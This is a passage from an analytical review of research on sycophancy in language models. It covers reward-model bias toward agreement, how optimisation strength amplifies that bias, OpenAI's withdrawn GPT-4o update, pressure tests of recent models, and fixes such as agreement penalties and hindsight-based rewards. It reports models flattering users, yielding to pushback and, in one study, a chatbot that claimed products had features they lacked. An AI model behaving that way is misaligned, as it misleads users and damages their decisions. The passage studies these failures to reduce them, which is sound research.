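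When users asked for advice in three of the datasets, 38% of preferred answers validated their feelings, compared with 33% of rejected ones. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred answers were also more likely to be indirect, for example by hedging or making suggestions instead of giving firm guidance. They were not significantly more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

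Accepting the user's framing is the closest of the three measures to agreeing with the user's beliefs, so this is weak evidence that raters reward such agreement. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test for sycophancy, notes that the validation measure counts any acknowledgement of feelings, even at the start of a correct and independent reply. An answer that begins "that sounds exhausting" and then tells the user they were in the wrong would count as validating.

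### Agreement with valid and invalid claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, address this problem by asking whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They used three datasets:

- Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, usually from two different models.
- HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose the more helpful answer in the role of the user.
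- Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four answers. Its creators designed it to study diverse values.

They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept the 41,783 in which the user made at least one claim. They split each four-way choice into pairs.

A language model then graded the answers. It first classified each claim, for instance as valid, invalid, unsupported by evidence, contested among experts, or unverifiable because it concerned the user's own experience. It then rated the answer on a seven-point scale from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

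| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The preference in the first two datasets is about as strong as the one for typical text that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer.

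Bhattacharjee and colleagues also report that raters in Community Alignment chose the single most agreeable of the four answers 5.3% of the time. This rate may be no lower than chance, depending on how often one answer was more agreeable than the other three. If that was true in 21% of the sets, raters choosing at random would pick the most agreeable answer in about 5.3% of all sets.

The gaps look different when they are broken down by the kind of claim:

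| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. Their conclusion fits HH-RLHF well but not Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap in the table is for invalid claims about morals or relationships, such as a user's unfair account of a quarrel.

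They published results only for groups of more than 100 pairs and don't give each group's size. If both groups for invalid moral claims were near that minimum, each gap would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 26 points between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, although this is one of the most striking of many contrasts.

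### Wrongly agreeing and wrongly challenging

An answer can be more agreeable than the alternative without being sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted answers that agreed with the user when the claim needed correction, and answers that challenged the user when it didn't.

| Share of pairs in which | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer wrongly agreed | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
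| Only the rejected answer wrongly agreed | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Only the preferred answer wrongly challenged | 5.9% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Only the rejected answer wrongly challenged | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.7% |

The gaps for wrongful agreement are only 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They are small partly because in most pairs, either both answers wrongly agreed or neither did. When only one answer wrongly agreed, it won 58%, 55% and 50% of the time, respectively. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena would therefore still give a reward model some training signal in favour of wrongful agreement.

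Raters were harder on answers that wrongly challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, such an answer lost 74% of the time to one that didn't challenge the user. An assistant unsure whether the user is right would therefore risk more by challenging them than by agreeing.

Raters often had to choose between two sycophantic answers. In a sample from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the grader classed 42% of answers as wrongly agreeing, but exactly one answer did so in only 15% to 20% of pairs, so both must have done so in about a third. The true share may be lower, because this grader flagged more answers than two others did.

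### What may explain the differences between datasets

In Chatbot Arena, users choose between answers to their own prompts by picking the one they like better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Community Alignment's annotators may have thought more explicitly about values, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were acting out a role. These differences fit the large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, since a user who describes a quarrel has a personal stake in hearing that they were right. The differences don't explain why the overall gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF.

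The datasets also contain different kinds of conversations. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF, and more users with low openness to feedback, meaning they seem defensive, want validation or treat the matter as settled. Community Alignment has more claims about morals and about users themselves.

The annotators' country may matter too. Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the gap was +10.1 for invalid factual claims and +3.4 for valid ones, the opposite of what one would hope. The first figure is based on 375 pairs from about 125 choices, too few to be confident that raters favoured agreement more when the claim was wrong. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the dataset's design keeps it from rewarding false agreement. A better test would have raters with different instructions compare the same pairs of answers.

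### How reliable the grades are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked the grader against human judgements. Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers for inappropriate agreement and discussed the cases on which they differed. The grader matched the majority label on 275, or 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged inappropriate agreement and most of the researchers didn't. On another 99 examples, it matched the consensus of five experts 93% of the time.

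These checks cover the yes-or-no judgement of inappropriate agreement, but the main gaps use the seven-step scale. When the researchers had two other language models grade the same pairs, any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the answers tied, only 54% to 61% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29 to 0.41, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All three still found a positive overall gap in every dataset. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real gap, so the direction is fairly secure, but the breakdown by type of claim is less certain because it comes from one grader.

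Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found the same tendency without asking a language model to grade the answers. They recorded three open models' internal activations for answers that agreed or disagreed with a user's stated opinion, and averaged the difference to get a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how far the answers in each model's preference data lay along this direction. For all three models, chosen answers lay further along it on average than rejected ones.

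The direction may partly reflect tone, since the datasets that scored highest contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad". Yang and colleagues also argue that preference data is not the main source of sycophancy. Measuring the gap between chosen and rejected answers can't settle that question, because it depends on the rest of training.

### Longer answers: information or padding

Longer answers also tend to get higher ratings, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, which adds that raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, so reward models can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

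A preference for length might offset a preference for bare agreement, because an answer that explains how to test yeast is longer than one that only blames it. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that penalising length uniformly can remove informative content.

Sharma and colleagues tested how the reward model used to train Claude 2 scored persuasive sycophantic answers against corrections of users' misconceptions. It scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time when the correction was short and gave no explanation, but usually scored the correction higher when it explained why the user was wrong. Even with an explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The short corrections had unusually strong competition, because the researchers had used a different reward model to pick each sycophantic answer as the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts.

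*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) says that reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are, and that they can also favour bold text and exclamation marks, which give the user no information.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) used school mathematics questions to separate length from content, because their answers can be shortened or lengthened while staying correct. A language model rewrote correct answers to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. An older reward model scored the wordier versions higher, but some of the best recent models penalised verbosity, so the bias isn't universal and developers can overcorrect it. Arithmetic is a narrow test, because extra words add little to a correct sum but might help someone choose between two medical treatments.

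Automated judges can favour length where people don't. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties and whose transcripts differed in length by at least five tokens. Every model tested as a judge favoured the longer answer.

Answer length could also distort the measured preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't adjust for length, so their gaps would be too large if agreeable answers tended to be longer and too small if they tended to be shorter. Sharma and colleagues' regression handles this better because it controls for ratings of concision and informativeness, though not for word count.

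### Whether the answer was new to the user

Extra detail can be information or padding, depending on the reader. Three paragraphs on testing yeast help a new baker but waste an experienced one's time. None of the preference datasets in these studies is described as recording whether the user was new to the subject or experienced, or whether the answer told them anything new.

There are partial exceptions. Sharma and colleagues' informativeness label marks which answer gives more "useful, relevant, and interesting information", but GPT-4 judged that from the conversation, without knowing what else the user knew. HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings don't show whether an answer was new to the user, since an answer can be generally helpful while repeating what a particular user knows. Chatbot Arena's voters know whether an answer was new to them and may take that into account, but the record of a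 vote doesn't separate novelty from agreement, style or anything else they liked.

The nearest substitute is Bhattacharjee and colleagues' label for openness to feedback. Someone who treats a claim as settled is probably surer of it than someone who asks an open question, so agreement probably tells them less. If raters mainly valued information, one might expect a weaker preference for agreement with users who had low openness. For valid claims, it was stronger in all three datasets:

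| User's openness to feedback | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| High | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |

This is suggestive, but openness is a poor measure of a user's prior. The label also reflects how defensive or upset the user seems, and a nervous person seeking reassurance may be far from certain. The less agreeable answer may also have wrongly challenged a valid claim, which would give a rater good reason to reject it even if the other answer said nothing new.

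## How training turns a preference for agreement into behaviour

Raters only slightly prefer answers that wrongly agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters in the HH-RLHF dataset chose such an answer over one that didn't wrongly agree 58% of the time. How much a preference like this changes an assistant depends on how hard developers optimise for the reward model's score and on what else they reward.

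### Two ways to use a reward model

Developers can train the assistant to earn higher scores. Training starts from a model that already follows instructions, and looks for the version of it with the highest value of

average reward − (1/k) · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier measured how far a reply moved the baker's belief. Here it measures how far the assistant's answers have moved from the starting model's. The penalty keeps the assistant from drifting into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. A larger k means a weaker penalty, so training pursues the reward harder. (In the earlier formula for typical text, k is 1/β.)

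The ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to

P · exp(k · r)

where P is the starting model's probability of giving the answer and r is the answer's score.

The other method, best-of-N selection, leaves the model as it is and sends the user the highest-scoring of N drafts.

### How a small gap in reward grows

Suppose the baker blames the yeast when the kitchen is too cold. The starting model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the baker 70%. For simplicity, assume all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another. If raters choose the agreeing answer 58% of the time, the reward model learns to score it log(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32, higher than the correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.32k). If raters instead choose the correction 58% of the time, training divides the odds of agreement by exp(0.32k).

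| Strength of optimisation (k) | Agreement if it scores 0.32 higher | Agreement if it scores 0.32 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 37% | 24% |
| 5 | 68% | 8% |
| 10 | 92% | 2% |

At k = 10, a preference that decides 58% of comparisons produces an assistant that agrees 92% of the time.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the drafts, so the size of the score gap doesn't matter. If each draft has a 30% chance of agreeing and agreement always scores higher, the assistant agrees whenever at least one draft does, which happens 76% of the time with four drafts and 99.7% with 16. Real scores overlap, so the effect is usually weaker.

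Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version of this result. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

Cov(A, exp(k · r)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers and Z is the average of exp(k · r). Since Z is always positive, agreement rises exactly when it covaries with the exponentiated reward. With p as the starting model's share of agreeing answers, the change is also equal to

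p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(k · r) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among the rest.

The factor p · (1 − p) is small when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer. If it agreed with the baker only 1% of the time, training at k = 5 would raise that to about 5%, compared with the rise from 30% to 68% in the table. Models should therefore become more sycophantic mainly on questions where they were unsure before training.

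When answers of the same kind get different scores, whether training increases or reduces agreement can depend on k. Average scores matter most when optimisation is weak, but the few best answers matter more as it gets stronger. Suppose a model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Most corrections score 0, but one in 20 is excellent and scores 4. Corrections average only 0.2, so agreement at first rises, to 56% at k = 0.5. It then falls to 42% at k = 1 and 5% at k = 2, as training increasingly favours the excellent corrections. A few unusually appealing flattering answers could instead make agreement rise under strong optimisation.

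### Reward gaps on test questions

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. In one example, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all 128.

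The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer and similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

On the other 60% to 70% of prompts, the correcting answers scored higher on average, so optimisation should make the assistant less sycophantic there. The researchers checked this with best-of-N sampling, using drafts from a different model. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others.

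Some of this result follows almost automatically, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But the test also shows that gaps measured on answers written to specific instructions predict what happens with answers a model writes normally. The two sets of instructions may have produced different tones as well as different verdicts, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have been scoring an encouraging style. Commercial reward models are often much larger and may be better at recognising a good correction.

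A mixture of positive and negative gaps can leave average sycophancy almost unchanged. If 35% of prompts had the positive gap in the baker's table and 65% had the negative one, average agreement would go from 30% to 29% at k = 5 and 33% at k = 10. At k = 10, though, the assistant would agree with 92% of the false beliefs in the first group and 2% in the second. A user with a misconception in the first group would be much worse off.

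Shapira and colleagues also report that a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the model it started from. This comparison covers one pair of models from a separate open-source project, which may have used a different training reward from those Shapira and colleagues measured.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues followed three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through their training and tested the copy that developers had saved after each main stage. Averaged over the three families, the results were:

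| Sycophantic behaviour | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons (three tests on each of three families), by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of about 0.3 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the preference data favoured agreement on some prompts and correction on others, although the study doesn't break its results down that way.

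Supervised fine-tuning changed two of the three behaviours much more than preference training did, and it also used between 7 and 43 times as many examples. For OLMo 3, the largest rise in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came from a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check. That rise is hard to attribute to raters' preferences.

This is good evidence for Yang and colleagues' view that preference data isn't the main source of sycophancy, but the models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters). Larger models that had already gone through preference training also wrote a sizeable part of the fine-tuning examples, so the small models may have picked up a tendency to agree by imitating assistants that had learned it from raters.

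### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and by 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was more specific. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and had changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward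 signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

If that is right, OpenAI's main reward discouraged sycophancy, as in the tests where Shapira and colleagues found negative gaps, until the update outweighed that effect. The role of thumbs data also fits their conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person shares any misconception in the prompt. Thumbs-up ratings normally come from the person who wrote the prompt.

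But OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It gave no figures for how the model would have behaved without the thumbs data. The episode is good evidence that changing the rewards can make an assistant noticeably more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about which reward was responsible.

OpenAI's checks before the release had some of the same weakness as the reward. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and relied on the users' verdict.

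### Automated judges told to value kindness

Training can reward agreement even without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied training in which a language model grades answers against a written rubric. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. They then had Claude Opus write a rubric for each value without mentioning sycophancy. Its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

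For each value, they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. One copy's rubric emphasised the value and the other's emphasised its opposite. Each copy wrote several answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the average for that prompt more likely.

After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests and the copies trained on its opposite in 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500, as one would expect if optimisation amplifies a small bias in the reward, and it may still have been growing at step 1,000.

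A neutral rubric is a fairer comparison than an opposite one. A copy trained with a neutral rubric scored 37.89%, so emphasising these values added only about 2 points. Of 20 values chosen at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. Kind-sounding rubrics can evidently teach sycophancy, but we can't tell from one small model and a hand-picked set of values how often this happens in commercial training.

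### A user profile placed before the question

A larger effect in the same study required no training. Many assistants store facts about their users and add them to the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote test messages as if from particular invented people, designed to draw agreement, and gave each message to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of its supposed author. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. Agreement rose in every model, by as little as 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and as much as 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

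Someone else's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on a match between the profile and the message. The effect was weaker when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated the two, with agreement only 2.42 points higher than with no added context. Past chats about personal matters also had a small effect, even when they came from a different person.

The profile is the closest parallel in this research to a recommender's record of someone's taste. Both help a system predict what a person will favour, but that prediction doesn't show whether the person would be better off with something else. Supporting a user's false belief can do more harm than recommending another film in a fan's favourite genre, however, because the user may act on the belief.

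The effect is probably smaller than 6.97 points in ordinary use. The study used synthetic people with complete profiles, and messages written to match those profiles, whereas a real assistant's memory is often incomplete and unrelated to the question. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it.

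### Deference to users or to any claim

All of these explanations treat sycophancy as something directed at the user. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad propose instead that models give too much weight to claims in their context generally, including the user's. (Itai Shapira also worked on the paper on reward.) They took exam questions that models had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a wrong answer, and varied the source they attributed it to.

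Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 followed the wrong answer far more often when it came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user. They also followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 90%. When a user and a professor endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the professor's more often than the user's. Checks confirmed that the models in the private-grader test understood who would see their replies, so misunderstanding can't explain why the audience made little difference.

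The researchers then looked for a shared mechanism in two smaller open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that seemed to support sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less often, while their reading, recall and coding stayed about the same. But they also accepted information from reliable sources less often, even when it would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same. Repeating the original search with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend only partly on the same weights.

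This is strong evidence against the idea that models hold a more accurate answer internally and agree only to please the reader. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that reward training makes them agree more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's theorem concerns how often answers agree with the user, regardless of what happens inside the model. Training could raise that rate by teaching a model to give users' claims too much weight, and the habit would then persist when a private grader reads the answers.

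The user's claim also shifted models' answers more than the same claim from an unnamed third party. Reward training might explain the difference, or models might treat hearsay as weaker evidence. Measuring the difference in the same model before and after preference training could help show which. If raters taught the model to defer to users in particular, the difference should be larger afterward.

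The newer account fits one fact that reward can't explain. In Yang and colleagues' tests, base models sided with users' opinions 72% of the time, before any training to please people. A model trained to continue text might treat an opinion in the prompt as a clue to what comes next. But this account covers only factual questions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or emotional validation, both of which were prominent in the GPT-4o update, so reward is still the better explanation for flattery.

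### How sycophantic current models are

Recent models still often give in during conversations designed to pressure them. *FIGS* tested eight models from 2026 in 390 ten-turn chats with a simulated user who kept pressing for a favourable answer. Grok 4.6 failed in 26.2% of the chats, GPT-6 Astra in 27.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64.4%. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 failed in roughly half or more. Of all the failures, 94% came after the first reply, so a single-question test would have missed them.

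The researchers favoured scenarios that another model had already failed, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. They also depend heavily on instructions. A prompt to put accuracy first cut Gemini's failure rate to 7.4%, but in a separate set of 110 chats, the share in which it responded poorly to users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) found a similarly wide range among 17 mostly older or smaller models. Gemini 3 Flash reversed its stance on 5.3% of topics and Mistral 7B on 55.7%, and more capable models generally reversed theirs less often. Gemini 3.8 Flash's poor result in *FIGS* suggests that this pattern doesn't hold for every kind of test.

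Even the ranking of models depends on what the user says. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had 11 models judge whether the narrators of 240 short stories had done something wrong. They then had the user either state the opposite opinion fairly confidently or express mild doubt without giving an opinion. To allow for models that change their minds unprompted, they subtracted the rate at which each model changed its verdict when the user said neither. Four of the models show how much the results can differ:

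| Model | Extra changes after an opposite opinion (points) | Extra changes after mild doubt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Models' rankings when users stated an opinion had almost no correlation with their rankings when users expressed doubt (−0.01). Anthropic describes Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, with slightly more discouraging or moralising "wet blanket" replies. Huang and Zhang also found Sonnet 5 less sycophantic when the user expressed doubt, but more sycophantic when the user stated an opinion. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers in these tests, although it adopted 21% of users' suggestions on Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's exam questions.

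An opposite opinion changed the models' verdicts most often on questions where they were unsure, as the factor p · (1 − p) would suggest. On the ten stories where Sonnet 5 had been close to evenly divided, it raised the rate of changed verdicts by 91.7 points, compared with 25.5 over the whole set. Most of the stories were easy for the models, so the overall figure understates the effect of a user's opinion on a hard question.

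## Rewarding what an answer adds

An assistant that never agreed with a false claim could still tell people nothing new. Researchers have proposed some rewards that discourage agreeing with false claims, and others that favor information, later results or variety. A reward can achieve one of these aims without helping with the others.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

The most direct correction lowers the reward for agreeing with a user who is wrong. In the paper that shows how training amplifies a gap in reward, Shapira and colleagues also propose replacing the reward r with

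r − λ · A

on prompts that contain a false premise. A is 1 if the answer agrees with the premise and 0 if it doesn't. They derive the smallest λ that stops training from raising agreement above the starting model's rate:

λ = max(0, (1/k) · log(m₁/m₀))

As before, k is the strength of optimisation, m₁ is the average of exp(k · r) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among the rest.

When the baker wrongly blames the yeast and every agreeing answer scores 0.32 higher than every correction, the penalty λ is 0.32 for every k. Training at k = 10 raises agreement from 30% to 92% without the penalty but leaves it at 30% with the penalty. Because the penalty lowers the scores of all agreeing answers by the same amount, training still favours a clear correction over a muddled one as strongly as before. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other way of preventing the increase changes the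 trained model less, as measured by KL divergence.

If scores vary within each group, λ depends on k. In the earlier example, where one correction in 20 was excellent, λ would be about 0.45 at k = 0.5 and zero at k = 1, because by then training reduces agreement on its own.

The formula prevents an increase but leaves the original 30% in place. This is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right that much sycophancy is present before preference training.

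Calculating λ separately for every prompt would also take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single λ that keeps average agreement from rising. But in the earlier mixture, where the reward favours agreement on 35% of prompts and correction on the rest, average agreement falls slightly at k = 5. The single λ is therefore zero, even though the assistant agrees with 68% of the false beliefs in the 35% group. At k = 10, a λ of about 0.07 brings the average back to 30%, but the assistant still agrees with 84% of the false beliefs in that group. A developer could choose a larger λ, but the formula wouldn't determine its value.

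Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their formula in training. The closest evidence is an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a reward model's internal activations to score each answer for sycophancy, and subtracted a multiple of that score from the reward. A language model then drafted feedback on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. The researchers used the reward to pick the best of up to 32 drafts.

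An unsycophantic model would be about equally positive whatever the user thought of the poem. As the number of drafts rose, the difference in positivity between liked and disliked poems grew with the original reward and shrank with the corrected one. This is good evidence that a penalty can reverse the effect of selection, at least for feedback on poems. It doesn't show that the feedback became more accurate, since nobody established how good the poems were, and Papadatos and Freedman left the question of whether the penalty harms other abilities for later work.

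The full proposal needs two detectors, one for agreement and one for false premises. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and Shapira and colleagues note that neutral answers are hard to tell from mild endorsements. Training would also tend to reinforce any agreement the detector misses. An assistant might learn to stop writing "you're right" and instead list only the facts that support the user's belief.

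Even perfect detectors wouldn't make answers informative. An answer that only tells the baker the yeast might not be the problem avoids the penalty just as well as one that explains what cold does to dough.

### Rewarding what the assistant learns

Other researchers reward information directly. In *Ask to Be Sure*, Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a film recommendation assistant to ask more useful questions. At each point in a conversation, they have the model write several lists of films the user might like, and use entropy to measure how much the lists differ. They calculate it from each film's share of the places on the lists, with higher places counting for more. The reward for a turn is the entropy before the assistant speaks minus the entropy after the user replies.

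Suppose the model writes five lists of five films. Without the extra weight for higher places, the entropy is 4.64 bits if all 25 films are different. If the user then answers the assistant's question by saying they want a French comedy from the 1960s, and all five lists become identical, the entropy falls to 2.32 bits. The reward for the question is the size of that drop, which is also 2.32 bits.

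Bai and colleagues compared this with a reward that combines finding the right film, a language model's opinion of how interactive the assistant is, and a small penalty for length. They tested a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on simulated users with a known target film:

| Training reward | Found the film, INSPIRED dataset | Found the film, ReDial dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.5% | 25.4% |
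| Right film, interactivity and length | 26.6% | 30.0% |
| Fall in uncertainty after one turn | 27.9% | 31.6% |
| Fall in uncertainty over the whole conversation | 27.0% | 32.8% |

The gains over the rival reward are small, but the new reward doesn't require a label for the right film. Without that label, it can reward an assistant for steering an undecided user into choosing a comedy, because the choice reduces the assistant's uncertainty whether or not the user will enjoy it.

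In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) use a cruder measure for assistants that conduct interviews. They collected 2,281 real dialogues, including oral histories and court proceedings, and gave each question one point for every person, place or other named entity that the reply mentioned for the first time. Repetitions and the interviewer's own mentions earn nothing. The average question earned 0.9 points, but one that prompted a very long story earned 223. Because the measure counts names, a veteran who lists the towns on a bus route earns the interviewer more points than one who explains in a sentence why they enlisted.

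De Lima and Yang call the reward minimal, and there's little sign that it improved the questions. Crowdworkers rated on a five-point scale how effectively each question probed for information. Models trained with the reward averaged 3.45, models trained only to imitate the interviews 3.57, and the real interviewers 3.71. Models that were prompted but not trained scored highest, at 4.17, perhaps because raters liked their longer and more polished questions.

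Both rewards measure what the system learns from the person. Better questions can lead to better advice later, but an assistant could get the maximum reward for finding out everything about the baker's kitchen without ever explaining why the bread is flat, which is what the baker wants to know.

Measuring what a person learns requires testing them. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) did this with people in the United States and India who discussed political issues with a chatbot. It measured knowledge gain as a person's score on a set of questions after the conversation minus their score before it. It recorded the change in confidence separately, which matters because agreement can make people more confident without teaching them anything.

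### Judging an answer by what happens later

If a good answer leads to a better result, a developer could reward the result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, give each reply the expected score of the whole conversation that follows it:

reward for a reply = E[task success − cost of length + interactivity]

where E averages over several possible continuations. A language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, and the simulation runs a few turns ahead.

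In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks what the user wants. A language model rated the code as more helpful when judging the replies on their own, but the question scored much higher after two or three simulated turns because it led to code that worked.

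The simulation can also specify what the user already knows, which an ordinary reward model is never given. But the simulation depends on the simulated user behaving like a real one.

In simulated tests, the best-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 16.5% of hard mathematics problems, while the original model solved 12.5% when instructed to ask questions. Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with an assistant. People were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the original, and finished 10.4% sooner. One user of the original complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything".

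On a separate set of questions, the training raised the share of ambiguous cases in which the model asked for clarification from 16% to 53%. But it also lowered the share of clear questions the model answered directly from 90% to 72%, so users who asked a clear question would often have to answer one first. Everyone in the writing study had an assistant, so the study doesn't show how much better their documents were than what they would have written alone.

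*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) changes when the rater judges the answer. During training, a language model plays a shopper who needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to rely on a chatbot for the details. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the chatbot straight after deciding what to buy. In the paper's method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the shopper rates the chatbot only after finding out whether the purchase meets the requirement.

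They then had 200 people try the two resulting chatbots. They measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, and less if a cheaper product would also have been suitable.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after seeing the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
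| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings. Yet on average, people would have been better off buying nothing than following the first chatbot, which had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Because utility is measured relative to buying nothing, this is strong evidence that immediate satisfaction can be a poor guide to marginal value.

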